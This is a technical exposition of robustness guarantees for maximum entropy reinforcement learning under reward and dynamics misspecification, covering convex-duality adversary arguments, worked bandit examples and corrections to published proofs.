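# Robustness of maximum entropy policies to reward and dynamics misspecification

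## The maximum entropy objective and what counts as a robustness guarantee

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In maximum entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL), the agent also earns a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by a number called the temperature. Researchers commonly add this bonus to help agents explore and to make training smoother. Another claim is that agents trained with the bonus are robust to misspecification, meaning that they still earn a reasonable return when the reward or environment they meet in use differs from the one they trained on. This claim has been proved for some kinds of difference.

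### A task with three states

The theorems describe tasks as Markov decision processes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. It has a start state, a good state and a bad state. At the start, the agent picks one of two actions, which we call left and right. Left leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state with probability 1 − p. Right leads to the good state with probability 1 − p and to the bad state with probability p. From the good or bad state, the agent returns to the start whatever action it takes. It earns a reward of 1 each time it leaves the good state and 0 otherwise.

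The transition kernel, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In this task a single number, p, determines the kernel. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state, and stationary if its probabilities depend only on the current state. The return is the sum of all rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1 so that later rewards count for less.

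If x is the probability of going left at the start, the expected return works out as

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,\bigl[xp+(1-x)(1-p)\bigr].$$

With γ = 0.9 and p = 1, always going left yields a return of 4.74, the maximum possible here, and always going right yields 0. When the agent can see the state and the kernel is fixed, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, so the ordinary reinforcement learning objective never favors a random policy over it.

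### The entropy bonus and the softmax policy

Entropy measures how random a choice is. For a policy in state s it is H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, when all are equally likely. The MaxEnt objective, in the form that Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, optimize, adds this quantity to the reward at every step:

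$$J_\alpha(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\bigl(r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where α is the temperature.

In a task with a single decision, the best policy has a closed form. Define the softmax policy σ(a) = exp(r(a)/α)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r(b)/α) over all actions b. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = α log σ(a) + α log Z, and putting this into the objective gives

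$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)+\alpha H(\pi)=\alpha\log Z-\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\sigma(a)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from σ, the expected log ratio of the two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The unique best policy is therefore σ, and its value is α log Z. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory on the same result.

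Consider a two-armed bandit, a one-step task with two actions, whose arms pay 2 and 1. At α = 1 the softmax policy pulls the better arm with probability 0.731 and the worse one with probability 0.269. Its expected reward is 1.731 and its entropy 0.582 nats, so the objective comes to 2.313. Always pulling the better arm scores only 2 on that objective, because it earns no bonus. Other temperatures give:

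| Temperature α | Probability of better arm | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 1.881 | 0.365 | 2.063 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.731 | 0.582 | 2.313 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 1.622 | 0.663 | 2.948 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 1.525 | 0.692 | 8.444 |

The expected reward falls all the way down the table, and the same holds in any finite decision process. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives the proof. Let π₁ be optimal at a temperature α₁ and π₂ at a higher one, α₂, and write J and H for each policy's ordinary return and its total discounted entropy. Each policy does at least as well as the other at its own temperature, so J₁ + α₁H₁ ≥ J₂ + α₁H₂ and J₂ + α₂H₂ ≥ J₁ + α₂H₁. Adding the two shows that H₂ ≥ H₁, and the first then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ α₁(H₂ − H₁) ≥ 0. A higher temperature therefore never raises return in the environment where the agent trains,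 so any benefit has to come from other environments. Pitis also points out that a temperature is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since multiplying both by ten leaves the policy unchanged.

When a task has several steps, the policy is still a softmax, but over a long-run value Q(s, a) instead of the immediate reward. Q counts future entropy as well as future reward, so the agent will give up some reward to reach states where it can act randomly with little loss. Future entropy doesn't affect the choice between left and right in the three-state task, because the good and bad states offer the same two interchangeable actions. When p = 1, Q is γ = 0.9 higher for going left than for going right, so at α = 1 the MaxEnt policy goes left with probability 0.711.

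Many systems penalize a policy's KL divergence from a reference policy π₀ instead of rewarding its entropy. The best one-step policy is then proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/α). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes language models to people's preferences, uses this form. The choice of reference can change the result considerably. If π₀ pulls the better arm of the bandit only one time in ten, the resulting policy at α = 1 pulls it with probability 0.232. *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) notes that the penalty reduces to the MaxEnt case when π₀ is uniform. This is because the KL divergence from a uniform policy equals the logarithm of the number of actions minus the entropy, which for the bandit is 0.693 − 0.582 = 0.111. The penalty and the bonus then give the same optimal policy, but the objective's value is 1.620 with the penalty and 2.313 with the bonus.

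### Performance against the worst case

Suppose now that the designer does not know p. The robust version of the problem looks for the policy with the best return under the least favourable conditions:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P},\;r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

Here 𝒫 is a set of kernels and ℛ is a set of rewards. Grand-Clément describes the kernel version as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary then picks a kernel from 𝒫, which might contain every kernel within the error bars of some data. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) limit the adversary with a budget ε, the maximum distance between the altered reward and the original.

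Let the set contain only p = 1 and p = 0. An agent that always goes left earns 4.74 under the first kernel and nothing under the second. A stationary policy that goes left with probability x is guaranteed the smaller of x and 1 − x, times 4.74. The best choice is x = ½, which guarantees 2.37, so randomness helps here even though it is useless when p is known. The MaxEnt policy trained on p = 1 at α = 1 falls between always going left and choosing evenly. It earns 3.37 under the kernel it trained on and 1.37 if the kernel is reversed, which is 1.37 less than always going left in the first case and 1.37 more in the second.

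Adapting to the outcome of the first step is a better defence here than randomizing alone. Grand-Clément considers a policy that chooses its first action by a coin toss, observes the resulting state, and from then on takes whichever action leads to the good state. With γ = 0.9, this policy secures 4.29 against either kernel. MaxEnt policies in the standard theory are stationary, so they cannot learn from the first step in this way.

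A policy can have a high average return and still do badly in the worst case. If p = 1 and p = 0 are equally likely, every stationary policy in this task averages 2.37, although the worst cases range from 0 to 2.37. If p = 1 nine times in ten, always going left has the best average of any stationary policy, 4.26, but its worst case is still 0. Eysenbach (2021), in *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems*, draws the same contrast with domain randomization, which trains an agent on many varied environments and maximizes its average return. That average depends on how many easy environments the designer includes, while the worst case depends only on which environments are in the set.

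The guarantees here concern return, but "robust" also has a second meaning. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies whether an agent keeps avoiding forbidden states when its actions become noisier. An agent can avoid those states while its return collapses, or keep a high return while entering them.

### What a guarantee has to state

Results in this field are either exact equalities or lower bounds. An exact equality means that the entropy-regularized objective equals the minimum return over some set, so a policy that maximizes one maximizes the other. A lower bound guarantees only that the return doesn't fall below a certain figure for any member of the set. Lower bounds vary greatly in usefulness. In the three-state task every reward is 0 or more, so "the return is at least 0" is true of every policy and every kernel and can't help choose between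 policies. Even a bound that does rank policies may rank them differently from their true worst cases. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove an equality for altered rewards, in effect a game against an adversary who sets the reward, and a lower bound for altered dynamics.

To use either kind of result, a designer needs to know the return it guarantees, the set of changes it covers and the reward on which the agent must train. The first two constrain each other. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of the guarantee: under every altered reward in the set, the policy earns at least the value of the regularized objective. For the bandit with the plain entropy bonus, that value is 2.313. The softmax policy earns only 1.731 under the original rewards,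 so the set covered by this guarantee cannot include them. The KL version guarantees 1.620, which the policy does earn under the original rewards. The policy is the same in both cases, so a guaranteed return means little unless the set it covers is also given.

For altered dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine's guarantee requires training the agent on a pessimistic reward, built from the logarithm of the reward the designer cares about and a term for the randomness of the environment. If the designer trains on the plain reward instead, the theorem still gives a guarantee, but for a different reward.

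### Many routes to the goal

The intuition behind the theorems came before their proofs. Haarnoja and colleagues argued in 2017 that a MaxEnt agent tries to learn all the ways of doing a task, while an ordinary agent learns only the best one, and that knowing several ways gives an agent more options when something disturbs it. If a new obstacle blocks the shortest route, a policy that sometimes takes other routes will still sometimes arrive. Eysenbach adds that a random policy keeps knocking itself off course during training, and so it practises recovering. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, observe that a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock loses to anyone who notices, while a player who mixes moves is hard to exploit.

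These pictures are plausible, but they do not show which disturbances a random policy survives. The two arms of the bandit can represent routes worth 2 and 1. If the first route is blocked and its reward drops to 0, the agent that always takes it gets nothing, while the softmax agent still gets 0.269. If the first route only deteriorates from 2 to 1.5, the deterministic agent gets 1.5 and the softmax agent gets 1.366. The random policy earns more only when the first route becomes worse than the second, and it earns less under milder damage.

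The entropy bonus also probably doesn't always produce many routes. It rewards policy entropy, which is how random the agent's action is in each state, rather than state entropy, which is how evenly the agent visits different states. Ashlag and colleagues argue that policy entropy typically scatters the agent's actions around one dominant path. An agent that wobbles down a single corridor can receive a large bonus at every step, but a locked door at the end will stop it just as it would stop an agent that walks straight.

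For years the link between entropy and robustness was a conjecture with some experimental support. Eysenbach and Levine proved the equivalence with a reward adversary in 2019, extending earlier work on maximum entropy and two-player games, and the theorem on dynamics followed in 2021. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin studied noise in the agent's observations in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and still wrote that the reasons for such robustness were not well understood.

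A proof therefore has to specify which rewards and transition kernels the adversary may choose, and whether that choice may depend on the agent's policy. It also has to show how the set of allowed choices grows or shrinks with the temperature, and how close the guaranteed return is to the true worst case. For changed dynamics, it must also give a training reward that a designer could compute.

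## How the entropy bonus acts as an adversary over rewards

Suppose the dynamics are the same in deployment as in training and only the reward is wrong. The entropy-regularized objective then equals the worst-case return over a set of altered rewards. The proof for a single decision takes a few lines of algebra, and extending it to many steps takes little extra work.

### Rewriting a penalty as an opponent's move

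A function is convex if a straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. The convex conjugate of such a function f is another function,

$$f^*(y)=\max_x\,[xy-f(x)].$$

The conjugate f*(y) is the greatest height by which the line through the origin with slope y rises above the graph of f. The conjugate of x² is y²/4. Under mild conditions, taking the conjugate twice recovers f, so f(x) is the maximum over y of xy − f*(y). Subtracting a penalty of x² from a score therefore has the same effect as letting an opponent add −xy + y²/4 to the score and choose y to minimize the result. The opponent's best choice is y = 2x, which lowers the score by x².

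For probability distributions, negative entropy is convex, and its conjugate is the log-sum-exp function, log Σ exp(Δ(a)), where Δ assigns a number to each action. With a temperature α and a reference policy π₀ that gives every action some probability, the relation becomes

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\max_\Delta\Bigl[\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta(a)-\alpha\log\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}\Bigr].$$

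This follows from the earlier softmax calculation, with Δ in place of the reward. If σ is the policy proportional to π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/α), the bracket equals α KL(π‖π₀) − α KL(π‖σ), which is greatest when σ = π. The maximizing Δ(a) is therefore α log(π(a)/π₀(a)), plus any constant that is the same for all actions.

### The change-of-measure bound

Now let Δ(a) be the amount by which an adversary lowers the reward for action a, so that the altered reward is r′ = r − Δ. A negative Δ is a raise. Write E_π for an average over the actions that π picks. The policy's return under the altered reward is E_π[r] − E_π[Δ], and the relation above limits how large E_π[Δ] can be. Rearranging gives the change-of-measure bound:

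$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r']\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[e^{(r-r')/\alpha}\bigr].$$

The name refers to the switch between distributions, since an average under π₀ is used to bound an average under π. The KL term depends on the policy π but not on the error. The last term measures the error as an agent following π₀ would encounter it, so it doesn't depend on π. The exponential makes large cuts in reward count for much more than small ones, especially at low temperatures.

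In the earlier bandit example, the softmax policy's expected reward is 0.269 after the better arm breaks and pays 0. With a uniform reference and α = 1, the bound guarantees 1.731 − 0.111 − 1.434 = 0.186, slightly less than the actual value. The difference of 0.083 is the term α KL(π‖σ), which the bound discards. The bound is an equality exactly when the error r − r′ equals α log(π/π₀) plus a constant, and the error from the broken arm doesn't have that form.

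The last term disappears from the guarantee if it is never positive, which requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[e^{(r-r')/\alpha}\bigr]\le 1.$$

Brekelmans and colleagues derive this condition as the limit on how the adversary may change the reward. The unaltered reward satisfies it because the exponential is 1 for every action. Cutting one action's reward pushes the average above 1, so the adversary has to raise another's to compensate. The broken arm violates the condition, with an average of 4.19.

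For every reward that passes, the policy earns at least E_π[r] − α KL(π‖π₀). The alteration α log(π/π₀) passes exactly, since the average of π/π₀ under π₀ is 1, and it brings the return down to that figure. So for every policy,

$$\min_{r'}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r']=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0),$$

where the minimum runs over all rewards that meet the condition. The right-hand side is the KL-regularized objective. Whichever policy maximizes it also has the best worst case over the set, and with a uniform π₀ that is the MaxEnt policy.

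### The worst-case reward in the bandit

The worst alteration takes α log(π(a)/π₀(a)) away from each action. This is positive for actions that the policy favours over the reference and negative for those it neglects. The adversary therefore cuts rewards where the agent collects them and returns some reward where the agent seldom goes. The outcome for four policies in the bandit, with α = 1 and a uniform reference, is as follows:

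| Policy | Chance of better arm | Return with correct rewards | Worst-case rewards (better arm, worse arm) | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 2 | 1.307, unlimited | 1.307 |
| Nearly greedy | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.412, 2.609 | 1.532 |
| Softmax | 0.731 | 1.731 | 1.620, 1.620 | 1.620 |
| Even | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2, 1 | 1.5 |

Compared with the greedy policy, the softmax policy earns 0.269 less when the reward is right and 0.313 more in the worst case. The adversary cannot exploit the even policy, but that policy earns less than the softmax policy in both cases.

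The greedy policy never pulls the worse arm, so the adversary can raise that arm's reward without increasing what the agent receives. Raising it by 3 lets the adversary cut the better arm's reward by 0.668. With larger raises, the cut approaches but never reaches log 2, or 0.693, so the greedy policy's reward always stays above 1.307. In this unusual worst case, the agent does badly mainly because it ignores an arm that has become extremely good.

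The adversary also chooses the rewards after seeing the policy. If it had fixed both arms at 1.620 in advance, the greedy policy would have earned 1.620, like every other policy. A designer's error made before training doesn't depend on the policy. If such an error lies in the set, the guarantee still holds but may be pessimistic.

### Indifference

In the softmax row, the two arms end up paying the same. This happens in general, because the best regularized policy is π(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/α)/Z, and therefore

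$$r(a)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}=\alpha\log Z$$

for every action. Once the adversary has made its move, the agent has no reason to prefer any action. It can't gain by changing its policy, and the adversary can't gain by changing the reward, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, prove indifference by contradiction. Suppose the agent's best policy left out some action. The adversary could then make that action arbitrarily attractive without penalty, and the agent would want to take it, so the policy could not have been the best. The constant α log Z is the best return that any policy can guarantee. Ortega and Lee note that as the temperature rises from near zero, this value moves from the highest available reward toward the average reward of the reference policy. In the bandit, it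 falls from 2 toward 1.5.

The worst-case rewards for other policies do not leave the agent indifferent. Under the worst case for the nearly greedy policy, the agent would do better to pull the arm whose reward is now 2.609.

### Many steps

In a longer task, let d(s) be the discounted number of visits that a policy makes to state s. The return is the sum over states of d(s) times the policy's average reward there. Altering the reward doesn't change where a given policy goes, so d(s) stays the same. Applying the one-step bound in each state, multiplying by d(s) and adding up gives

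$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r'_t\Bigr]\ge\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\Bigl(r_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_t-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[e^{(r-r')/\alpha}\bigr]_t\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

where the subscript t means that the quantity refers to the state at step t. If the altered reward meets the adversary's condition in every state, the last term again drops out. The bound is then tight when the adversary takes away α log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) in each state that the policy visits. Changed dynamics would change d(s) as well, which is why this proof covers errors in the reward only.

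In the three-state task with p = 1 and α = 1, the MaxEnt policy goes left with probability 0.711. The adversary lowers the reward for going left by 0.352 and raises the reward for going right by 0.548. Going left still leads to the good state, whose reward is worth 0.9 at the start, so both actions are now worth 0.548 (0.9 − 0.352 = 0.548) and the agent is again indifferent. The adversary changes nothing in the good and bad states because the policy is already uniform there. The policy's return falls from 3.37 to 2.88. An agent that always goes left gets a return of 4.74 with the correct reward, but only 1.09 when the adversary responds to it.

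Here the adversary evens out long-run value rather than immediate reward. Let V(s) be the optimal regularized value of a state and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a there and continuing optimally. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the worst-case cut for the optimal policy is Q(s, a) − V(s), so each action is worth V(s) after the cut. In their grid-world example, the agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving onto it and raises the rewards for moving up or down toward the water. With weak regularization, the policy is nearly deterministic and the adversary is much weaker.

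There is another way to write the worst-case reward, which Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, give:

$$r'(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a],$$

where s′ is the next state. If one adds up these rewards along any path with discounting, each later V appears once with a plus sign and, on average, once with a minus sign. Only the value of the starting state remains. Every policy therefore earns the same return under this reward, whatever route it takes. In the three-state task, always going right also earns 2.88 against the adversary's reply to the MaxEnt policy.

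### The game before it concerned rewards

Maximum entropy had a game-theoretic interpretation in statistics well before anyone applied it to an agent's rewards. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) considers a forecaster who announces a probability distribution q over possible outcomes. Nature then draws an outcome x from a distribution P, and the forecaster loses −log q(x), which is large if the forecaster gave x a very low probability. The forecaster knows only that P belongs to some set, such as all distributions with a certain mean.

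If the forecaster knew P, the best announcement would be P itself, with an expected loss equal to the entropy of P. Nature therefore maximizes an informed forecaster's expected loss by choosing the distribution with the highest entropy in the set. Grünwald and Dawid show that, when the set is closed and convex, announcing this distribution also minimizes the worst-case expected loss for a forecaster who doesn't know P. When the set fixes a mean, the logarithm of the maximum entropy distribution is a linear function of the quantity with the known mean, so the forecaster's expected loss is the same for every P in the set. Similarly, both arms of the bandit end up worth 1.620.

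They credit Topsøe with describing the connection for ordinary entropy in 1979, and they extended it to other loss functions, each with its own generalized entropy. They did not treat the result as an argument for maximizing entropy, noting that minimax reasoning has problems of its own. The same caution applies to reward robustness. The two objectives are algebraically equal, but that doesn't establish whether a designer should care about the worst case over this set.

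Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the game to sequences of decisions. Their forecaster predicts an agent's next action from the dynamics and some average features of the agent's past behaviour. Causal entropy is the sum of the uncertainty about each action given only what has happened so far. The entropy of a whole trajectory would also include the randomness of the environment's transitions (*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Ziebart and colleagues prove that the distribution with the highest causal entropy minimizes the forecaster's worst-case loss. This distribution has the same form as a MaxEnt policy, a softmax over long-run values.

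In this version, nature still chooses the behaviour that the forecaster must predict. The theorem bounds only the prediction error, so it gives no guarantee about the return of an agent that acts according to the same softmax formula.

### From payoffs to reinforcement learning

In Ortega and Lee's game, the agent makes a single choice and incurs a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. The adversary subtracts C(a) from each action's payoff and incurs a penalty of Σ π₀(a) exp(C(a)/α). They show that the agent's best policy in this game also maximizes the KL-regularized objective. The two problems have different values because the theorem leaves out a constant and counts the adversary's penalty as part of the score. For the bandit at α = 1, the value of the game is 2.620 and that of the regularized objective is 1.620. The result explains why a regularized agent randomizes, but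 a guarantee about return also requires replacing the adversary's penalty with a limit.

They also point out that any sequential task can count as a single choice, if the agent picks its entire plan at the start. This keeps the mathematics short but hides the dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine worked with the sequential problem directly in 2019, with one player choosing the policy and the other the reward. Their 2021 paper contains the version that later work usually cites, Theorem 4.1. It takes α = 1, a finite reward, an episode of fixed length without discounting, and a policy that gives every action some probability. For every such policy, Eysenbach and Levine state, the MaxEnt objective equals the lowest return over the rewards r′ that satisfy

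$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\log\sum_a e^{\,r(s_t,a)-r'(s_t,a)}\Bigr]\le\epsilon.$$

The proof replaces this limit with a penalty on the adversary, writes the altered reward as a deviation from the original, and applies the conjugate relation at each step. Eysenbach and Levine call it a simple extension of the work on forecasting games.

Their budget covers the whole episode, so the adversary can reduce rewards a lot in some states and less in others. This doesn't lower the minimum, because the state-by-state bounds add up to the same total, but the set of allowed rewards then depends on which states the policy visits. The condition from Brekelmans and colleagues applies in each state separately and is the same for all policies, which makes it easier to compare two policies against the same errors.

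The printed theorem requires a positive ε, but the algebra gives a minimum equal to the MaxEnt objective minus ε, so the minimum matches the objective only when ε is zero. In the bandit, a budget of 0.1 lets the adversary take a further 0.1 off both arms. The error occurs where the proof replaces the budget limit with a penalty and drops the constant ε. The printed proof of the conjugate relation also omits the probability of the state as a factor, and so concludes that this probability is 1. Neither mistake affects which policy is best, because a fixed ε lowers every policy's minimum by the same amount and restoring the missing factor gives the correct relation. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine use a set with a budget of zero.

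Husain and colleagues extended the result from entropy to any concave objective that depends on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. Maximizing such an objective gives the same value as a game in which the adversary picks a reward, incurring a penalty determined by the objective's conjugate, and the agent responds as well as it can. Besides entropy bonuses, this covers imitation learning, where the agent copies demonstrations and has no reward, and exploration for its own sake.

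They also prove that the policy learned with a regularized objective is optimal for the worst-case reward even without the regularizer, a result they call striking. It is less informative than it seems for entropy and KL penalties, because every policy earns the same return under the worst-case reward they derive, so every policy is optimal for it, including the greedy one. The protection comes from a policy's lowest return over the whole set of rewards, which does differ between policies.

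In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) start with a set of possible rewards and work out which penalty on the policy protects against it. They show that policy iteration, a standard method for solving decision processes, converges as fast on the reward-robust problem as on the ordinary one. A designer can therefore get this kind of robustness by adding a penalty, without training a second agent as the adversary.

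Brekelmans and colleagues combined these ideas in 2022. They turned the adversary's penalty into the explicit condition on altered rewards given above, and extended the indifference result from one decision to many. They also allowed penalties other than KL, some of which lead the agent to give poor actions zero probability. Indifference then holds only among the actions the agent still takes.

A regularizer can also measure the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy instead of using entropy alone. With the plain entropy bonus, the worst-case reward is r − α log π, which equals 2.313 on both arms of the bandit. With the KL regularizer, it is 1.620 on both arms.

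## How large the set of covered reward errors is

The bandit's softmax policy has a guarantee of 2.313 with the plain entropy bonus and 1.620 with the KL penalty, and each guarantee covers a different set of altered rewards. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these sets about whether the policy can withstand lower rewards and whether a higher temperature helps.

### A set that leaves out the trained reward

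With a budget of zero and a temperature α, the condition that Eysenbach and Levine place on an altered reward r′ in each state is

$$\sum_a e^{(r(a)-r'(a))/\alpha}\le 1.$$

If r′ equals r, every term in the sum is 1, so the sum is the number of actions. The trained reward therefore fails the condition whenever more than one action is available. Since every term is positive, each must then be below 1, so r′ must exceed r for every action. The worst-case reward, r − α log π, is likewise never lower than r, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive.

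When actions are continuous, their probability density can exceed 1, so the worst-case reward can fall below the original for some actions. The sum over actions also becomes an integral, whose value depends on the units. Measuring a robot's movements in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the integral by 100 and shifts the boundary of the set by α log 100.

In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine report that raising the temperature makes this set smaller, which they call somewhat surprising. This happens because every covered reward is higher than the original, and dividing the increase by a larger α brings its exponential term closer to 1, which makes the sum larger. For example, if the reward for both arms of the bandit increases by 0.5, the new reward is in the set at α = 0.5, where the sum is 0.736, but not at α = 1, where the sum is 1.213.

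However, the guaranteed return also rises with the temperature, which shrinks the set. At α = 0.5 the guarantee is 2.063, and the policy earns 2.381 under the raised rewards. At α = 1 the guarantee is 2.313 but the policy earns only 2.231, so the theorem can hold only if the set excludes this reward function.

The same appendix also discusses which other rewards belong to the same set as a given altered reward. Its text is inconsistent about whether higher temperatures cover more or fewer of these rewards, but according to the plot's caption they cover more.

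### Counting from the average

Brekelmans and colleagues trace these conclusions to a missing constant. Their condition limits the average under the reference policy instead of the sum. For a uniform reference, this raises the limit on the sum from 1 to |A|, the number of actions, so the trained reward lies on the boundary. Every reward in the new set is a reward from the old set minus α log |A|, and the guarantee falls by the same amount. The set now includes rewards that are lower for some actions and higher for others. They argue that this is the sensible way to analyze an entropy bonus, since a designer usually worries about rewards that turn out lower than expected.

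Ashlag and colleagues put both the constant and the budget into one formula. In a single state, their condition and guarantee for policy entropy are

$$\log\sum_a e^{(r(a)-r'(a))/\alpha}\le\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}+\log|A|,\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r']\ge\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\alpha\bigl(H(\pi)-\log|A|\bigr)-\epsilon.$$

At ε = 0, this is the normalized set. Eysenbach and Levine's zero-budget set corresponds to ε = −α log |A|, a negative budget, so their adversary must add reward before it can remove any. Ashlag and colleagues' printed formula for the worst-case reward omits the term α log |A|. For the bandit, it gives 2.313 on both arms, although their formula for the guaranteed return correctly gives 1.620.

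At α = 1, the two ways of counting compare as follows. The softmax policy is the best choice in every row.

| Budget counted from the sum | Budget counted from the average | Guaranteed return | Rewards in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.693 | 2.313 | Raises only |
| 0.693 | 0 | 1.620 | Includes the trained reward |
| 1 | 0.307 | 1.313 | Includes a cut of 0.307 to both arms |
| 2.127 | 1.434 | 0.186 | Includes the broken arm that pays 0 |

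Both counts give the policy the same protection. The normalized count is easier to use, because a budget of zero then means the original reward is just inside the set. All budgets below are normalized.

### How much reward an action can lose

The budget that a given error requires is the last term of the change-of-measure bound:

$$b=\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[e^{(r-r')/\alpha}\bigr].$$

An error belongs to the zero-budget set when b is zero or less. No single term of the average can then exceed 1, so the reward for an action a can fall by at most α log(1/π₀(a)). Eysenbach and Levine use a temperature of α = 0.2 in their reward experiments. At that temperature, with four actions and a uniform reference, the limit is 0.277.

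The adversary can approach that limit only by raising the rewards of the other actions further. If the other three rewards each rise by 1, the first can fall by 0.276. If they each rise by 0.1, it can fall by 0.156, and if they stay the same, it cannot fall at all. The limit grows slowly with the number of actions, reaching 0.921 for a hundred. It also depends heavily on the reference policy. If the reference policy takes an action nine times in ten, that action's reward can fall by at most 0.021 at the same temperature.

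In the zero-budget set, the average cut under the reference policy can also never be positive, because the exponential is convex. An agent that acts at random therefore earns at least as much under every reward in the set as under the original. The set still covers errors that move reward from some actions to others.

Errors outside the set can still be harmless. If the reward for every action is 0.1 lower, the average exponential at α = 0.2 is 1.649, above the limit of 1. But the required budget is 0.1, and every policy loses exactly that much per step, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

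A policy can still exceed its guaranteed return under an error outside the set. Suppose the better arm of the bandit gives a reward of 1.9 instead of 2 and the other arm still gives 1. This error fails the zero-budget condition, yet the softmax policy at α = 1 has a return of 1.658, more than the guaranteed 1.620. For a single known policy, the rewards that meet the guarantee fill a half-plane, and the robust set covers only part of it. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the slope of the robust set's boundary at the worst-case reward gives the ratio of the policy's action probabilities. The edge of the half-plane has the same slope and touches the set at that point. The smaller set has the advantage of applying to every policy at once, each with its own guarantee.

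The guarantee weakens over long tasks because the KL penalty accumulates. With four actions and α = 0.2, a deterministic policy incurs a penalty of 0.277 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted number of steps is 100, so the policy's guaranteed return is 27.7 below its nominal return, the return under the original reward. The gap is 19.0 for a policy that, in each state, takes one action with probability 0.9 and splits the remaining probability evenly among the other three.

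A gap of that size matters more when returns are small. If the agent can get a reward of 1 at every step, returns go up to 100 and a guarantee 27.7 lower is still informative. If the task gives a reward of 1 only once, a nearly deterministic policy has a negative guarantee, which is useless when rewards can't be negative. The policy that maximizes the regularized objective avoids this because its guarantee is never below the return of the uniform policy. However, it stays close to uniform to achieve this, which lowers its return in the original task.

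### A worked example with continuous actions

Eysenbach and Levine also calculate a set for an agent that picks a number a between −10 and 10. Besides a task reward, the agent pays a penalty of (a − a\*)² for straying from a desired action a\*. The adversary moves the desired action by Δa and halves the weight of the penalty. At α = 1, completing the square gives

$$\int_{-10}^{10}e^{r-r'}\,da=\int_{-10}^{10}e^{\Delta a^2-\frac12(a-a^*+\Delta a)^2}\,da\approx\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{\Delta a^2},$$

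provided that the peak is a few units away from the ends of the interval. The logarithm is Δa² + ½ log 2π, or Δa² + 0.919. The printed answer adds log 20, which is 2.996. The interval has length 20, but the integral has already taken its length into account, so the extra term shouldn't be there.

The mistake in the printed formula makes the set look much smaller than it is. With a budget of 4 per step, by the paper's count, the desired action can move by 0.29 under the printed formula and by 1.76 under the corrected one. In the normalized count, log 20 does appear, but with a minus sign, because the average divides the integral by 20. The required budget is then Δa² − 2.077, so a budget of zero covers shifts of up to 1.44.

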